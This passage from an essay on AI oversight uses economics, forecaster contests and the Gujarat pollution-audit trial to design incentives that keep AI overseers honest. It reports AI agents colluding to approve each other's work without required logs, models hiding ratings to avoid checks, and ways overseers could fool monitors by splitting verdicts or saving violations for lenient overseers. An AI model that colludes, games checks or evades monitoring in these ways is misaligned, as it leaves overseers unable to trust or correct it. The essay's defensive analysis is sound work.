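The pair therefore loses least from false dissent on difficult cases, where the company most needs an honest second opinion. If one alarm is enough to stop the agent, false dissent also causes a false alarm on every harmless action where the pair uses it.

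Paying the bonus only when a check confirms the dissenting verdict does much to deter a single overseer from reversing its verdict to win the bonus. An overseer that is 90% sure of its verdict would reverse it only for a bonus above 80 points, since the reversed verdict would be right just one time in ten. But a pair can hedge by giving opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, because one of them must be right. On a checked case, two honest overseers that are certain of the answer earn 20 points between them, while a pair that splits its verdicts earns 10 plus the bonus. Splitting earns more once the bonus exceeds 10 points, the reward for a correct verdict.

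The thresholds for the flat bonus rise in proportion to the share of cases checked. Checking 20% instead of 5% raises those for certain overseers from 0.5 and 0.25 to 2 and 1. The thresholds of 80 and 10 points don't change, because in that scheme the company pays both the bonus and the reward for a correct verdict only on checked cases. The company could also pay for accuracy alone and choose diverse overseers itself, so that overseers have no bonus to exploit.

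*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) links rewards more subtly than a flat bonus does. It designs a contract for two agents with unknown biases, in which one agent's incentives depend on what the other does. If the designer knows the general form the biases can take, competition between the agents reveals them and brings the outcome close to the ideal. But because each agent can affect what the other earns, the design would need a separate test against agents that share their gains.

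### Forecasters who exaggerate their differences

Economic forecasters have a similar reason to stand out. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) points out that the most accurate forecaster gets far more attention than the runner-up. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) works out how this incentive affects forecasts when many people compete and only the closest wins.

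Each forecaster in their model has information that everyone shares and a private signal. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two. If ν is the precision of the shared information and τ the precision of the signal, the honest weight on the signal is

τ / (τ + ν)

In the contest, forecasters instead give their signals a weight of

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / (2ν)

which is always larger. Suppose the shared information points to growth of 2%, a forecaster's private signal points to 4%, and the two are equally precise. The honest forecast is 3%. The contest weight is 0.618 instead of 0.5, so the forecaster announces 3.24%.

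A forecast slightly away from the best estimate is almost as likely to be right, and fewer rivals would share the prize, so the forecaster gains more than they lose. The relative distortion is greatest for forecasters with little private information. If the private signal is only a hundredth as precise as the shared information, an honest forecast gives it a weight of about 1%, while a contest forecast gives it about 9.5%.

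Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. Forecasters who don't know their own ability, and whose audience expects honesty, want to shift their forecasts towards the shared view to seem well informed. Once the audience allows for this, the forecasts become vaguer but have no systematic bias. Forecasters who know their ability well may instead exaggerate how far they differ from the shared view. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies find exaggeration, including among analysts who predict company earnings, although some economists doubt that the older evidence is statistically reliable.

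A contest does less damage to the reports than a bonus for disagreement, because the forecaster still moves in the direction of the private signal and a reader who knows the formula can undo the exaggeration. In the example, the forecast of 3.24% is 1.24 points above the shared view. Dividing 1.24 by 0.618 gives the signal's distance from the shared view, 2 points, and from that the reader can work out the honest forecast of 3%. A company could make the same correction if its overseers reported probabilities and exaggerated predictably, but it couldn't correct yes-or-no verdicts that an overseer occasionally reversed.

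These forecasters compete without making deals. If they could share the prize, they might spread their forecasts across the likely outcomes so that one of them would win, just as the two overseers can split their verdicts.

### Paying for opposite cases

Courts handle the problem differently, by having each side argue its own case. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why hiring two people with opposite aims can cost less than hiring one impartial investigator when the principal pays according to the decision and can't see how hard anyone searched.

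Suppose the company can stop an agent's project, let it run freely or keep it under restrictions. A search for evidence for stopping it succeeds 40% of the time, and so does a separate search for evidence for letting it run freely. Each search uses 1 point. If both succeed or both fail, the company keeps the restrictions.

A single investigator who earns a reward whenever the decision changes has little reason to search twice. One search changes the decision 40% of the time, and two searches change it only 48% of the time because the second may cancel out the first. Each search costs the investigator 1 point, so the second is worthwhile only if the reward is at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 points. At that reward, the company pays an average of 6 points for work that costs 2. An investigator who finds evidence for both sides can also collect the reward by hiding the evidence for one side.

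Now suppose one advocate earns a reward if the company stops the project, and another earns one if the company lets it run. When both search, each wins 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time, so a reward of 1/0.24 ≈ 4.2 points is enough to cover each advocate's search cost on average. The company pays 2 points on average, which is what the two searches cost.

This saving disappears if the advocates collude. They can take turns so that only one searches in each case. The searcher wins 40% of the time, so the pair earns an average of 1.67 points for a search that costs 1 point, whereas two honest searches would leave it no profit. To make two searches worthwhile for a pair that shares its gains, the company would have to raise the reward back to 12.5 points, because the pair faces the same choice as the single investigator.

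Other models also favour competition. Gentzkow and Kamenica study people who each try to persuade a decision-maker. They show that, in their setting, replacing collusion with competition, adding more persuaders, or making their interests less alike can't reduce the information revealed. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones, and extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information itself as well as the decision.

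If the company can check evidence, rewarding it directly removes the advocates' gain from taking turns. A reward of 2.5 points for each genuine piece of evidence covers a search that succeeds 40% of the time, and doesn't depend on what anyone else finds. In this simple example, a single investigator would do just as well. Luo and colleagues applied a related principle by rewarding approval only if the required log had arrived. The agent under review could still offer an overseer more than 2.5 points to hide evidence, so the reward would also have to satisfy Tirole's condition.

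## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested some of these ideas on real auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year trial they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial covered 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, around the state's two largest cities.

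### Auditors who depended on the plants

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors get work.

The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. In practice, the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. Low prices may explain why the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while taking all the measurements properly at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

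### Four changes

Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.
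- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

### Fewer false reports, less pollution

To find out how honest the old system was, the colleges also repeated readings at some of its plants without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit.

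Plants knew the audit dates in advance and may have run cleaner on those days. But the back-checks also found very low readings more often than the auditors reported them, which suggests that many auditors wrote down a passing number instead of measuring.

The table covers all pollutants. The figures for the new system come from the trial's estimated differences between the two groups:

| | Old system | New system |
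|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False compliance (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

False compliance therefore fell by about 80%, but auditors in the new system still placed 39% of soot readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found 14%.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at those in the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

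The worst polluters cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was known to act on them. The agents that objected to cheating in DeepMind's mathematics experiment had no comparable authority to act on their objections.

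### What the trial can credit to each change

Random assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together at the same plants, so the trial shows only their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that these reforms also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, plants would still seek out lenient auditors, and without an adequate fee, even a randomly assigned auditor might skip the measurements.

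Accuracy pay started a year into the new system, which provides separate but weaker evidence of its effect. When it started, reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after falling during the first year. This suggests that accuracy pay made reports more honest, assuming that nothing else changed between the two years that affected one system more than the other. Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own, since auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after a recent surprise check.

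In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Auditors working under both reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. The company should therefore be wary of a good record that an overseer earned under different incentives.

### Independence without diversity

The reform protected auditors from the plants they audited, but it did not make the auditors differ from one another. They all followed the same standard procedures, and the colleges back-checked their readings with the same technology. If that technology had missed a pollutant, auditors and back-checkers would have got the same wrong reading, and the auditors would still have earned their accuracy bonus.

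The reform worked because the auditors' main problem was that they had a motive to lie. The trial is good evidence that a principal can reduce collusion between an overseer and the party it checks without making overseers more diverse. It gives no evidence about correlated failure, which the reform would not have changed.

Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but had not introduced on-site rechecking by 2019. The trial didn't test this partial version, which may be less effective than the full package if its parts depend on one another. India's Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to TaxTMI.

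### Who chooses the overseer

Taking the choice of auditor away from the plant has a direct counterpart for AI, even when the overseer doesn't care about money. Suppose the engineers who run a company's agent can also replace its overseer. An overseer that blocks many actions slows them down, so they try others and keep the one that interferes least. After a few replacements the company has a lenient overseer, although nobody bribed it and it never intended to be lenient. In a survey of possible AI counterparts to human anti-collusion measures, Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team tuning an agent should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion or imposing penalties.

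Random assignment is less useful when the overseers are copies of the same model. If an agent colludes with one of five different overseers, a random draw gives it that overseer a fifth of the time, but if all five are copies, the draw makes no difference. The agent also mustn't be able to tell which overseer it has, or it can save its violations for a lenient one.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing models from different providers. They base this partly on pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but those didn't test mixed providers.

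### Checks that don't depend on the verdict

Back-checks also carry over to AI overseers, as long as an overseer can't influence which of its verdicts the company checks. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a different setting. A language model answers a question, then rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A checker tests a part by replacing it several times and measuring how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the squared difference between its rating and that frequency.

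Checks are expensive, so it seems sensible to concentrate on the parts that the model rates as important. But then a model that rates everything at zero escapes checking. Honesty costs points too, because a few replacements measure influence only roughly. If p is the rating, Δ the true influence and n the number of replacements, the average loss from a check is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1−Δ)/n

With a true influence of 0.5 and three replacements, an honest rating loses 0.083 points per check and a rating of zero loses 0.333. Suppose the checker reserves a share α of its checks for parts chosen regardless of their ratings. If every part has the same influence, rating honestly scores better than rating everything at zero when α × 0.333 exceeds 0.083, so α has to be above 25%. If the true influence is 0.9, an α of about 4% is enough.

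In simulations, a score-maximising agent falsely rated 37% of the parts at zero when checks followed the ratings. Reserving 10% of the checks raised honest ratings to about 98%. Five real models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families also switched between hiding and honesty as the rule changed, but they did so reliably only when Zhang and colleagues showed them a table of the payoffs. They responded much less when they had to work out the incentive from a description of the rule.

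The company would create the same problem if it reviewed only its overseers' alarms, to catch false ones, because an overseer could then avoid scrutiny by approving everything. Gujarat's back-checks prevented this by covering a random sample of all readings, including those that looked compliant.

### Penalties for agents that already collude

Cahyono tested penalties on the pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without the required log. The reward for correct verdicts continued, but each approval without the log now cost 10 points. In some runs, the agents only saw a lower reward, while in others a message also named the violation. The table shows how often both agents still approved:

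| Model | No penalty | Penalty only | Penalty and message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The penalty only cancelled the 10 points that a correct approval earned, so a larger one might have worked better. The agents also read about the penalty in their records rather than being retrained, which may be why an explanation mattered so much. By contrast, Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned directly from their rewards, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated collusion.

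Warning AI agents that they will be monitored does not replace enforcement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents their behaviour or reasoning would be monitored generally reduced collusion only slightly. Collusion increased significantly when an agent that had been implicitly prompted to collude was told that its thoughts would be monitored.

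### Leniency for the first to report

The Gujarat reform didn't offer auditors anything for confessing, whereas competition authorities usually give full immunity to the first member of a cartel that reports it. Idowu and colleagues cite a cartel of European truck makers, in which MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel.

The offer works by making each member afraid that another will report first. Suppose two overseers each gain 10 points by colluding, with a 10% chance of discovery and a penalty of 20. Staying silent is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points if neither reports. The company offers 5 points and immunity to whichever reports first, and penalises the other. If s is the chance that the partner reports first, silence is worth

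8 × (1−s) − 20 × s = 8 − 28s

This falls below 5 once s exceeds about 11%, so a small amount of distrust is enough to make reporting worthwhile, even though the reward is less than the gain from successful collusion.

Copies may lack that distrust. If each overseer expects its copy to make the same choice, silence is the better option, because joint silence is worth 8 points while joint reporting averages −7.5 (one earns 5 and the other loses 20). This result depends on how the copies reason about each other, as in Jermyn's argument, but it suggests that leniency would work better on a panel of different models.

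Idowu and colleagues raise several other problems. Agents could file false reports, take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards, or punish a partner that reported them. An agent that drifted into collusion during training may not represent its behavior as collusion, in which case it would have nothing to confess.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) addresses false reports and retaliation with a scheme for embodied agents, which are AI systems with a physical body, such as a robot. Each agent pays an honesty deposit. Agents report anonymously and must stake an amount equal to the deposit, which discourages false accusations. The paper proves that with a large enough deposit, any rational agent does better by reporting than by colluding. But anonymity offers little protection on a small panel, because if only two overseers are colluding and one reports, the other knows who did it.

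### Overseers that can be copied or reset

A Gujarati audit firm could lose its licence and future income. An AI overseer may not value either, and Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can slightly modify a penalised model and redeploy it under a new name. This is a serious problem for a regulator dealing with other organisations' agents, but it matters less to a company that runs its own overseers and knows which model each one uses. The company can apply rewards and penalties through training, or stop using an overseer that performs badly on spot checks.

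Resetting an overseer after each action weakens any threat of future punishment. If the company still uses resets to prevent collusion, they have to be complete. When Cahyono deleted only one type of record (the agents' past messages, their private notes or the reasons for their verdicts), the agents kept approving each other in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted record.

The way auditors were paid for accuracy also needs to change for AI overseers. Gujarat ranked its auditors against one another, so the average payment stayed at 45,000 rupees however honest they were as a group. This probably did little harm with dozens of competing firms. But three AI overseers could all become equally lenient without lowering their combined reward, and copies of one model would do so automatically if they made the same mistakes. Rewarding each overseer against a fixed standard of accuracy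 would avoid this.

The back-check is the hardest part to copy. A second team can take another water sample, but no instrument can measure whether a database transfer was legitimate. The company would need trusted people to investigate, so it could afford far fewer checks. If its agent takes 5,000 actions a day, checking 20% of them would mean 1,000 investigations a day. Checking 1% would mean 50, but the reward or penalty for each check would have to be 20 times as large to give an overseer the same average incentive. Using another AI for the back-checks would be cheaper, but it could share the overseers' blind spots or collude with them. Duflo and colleagues similarly warned that the effects of their own reform might fade if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.
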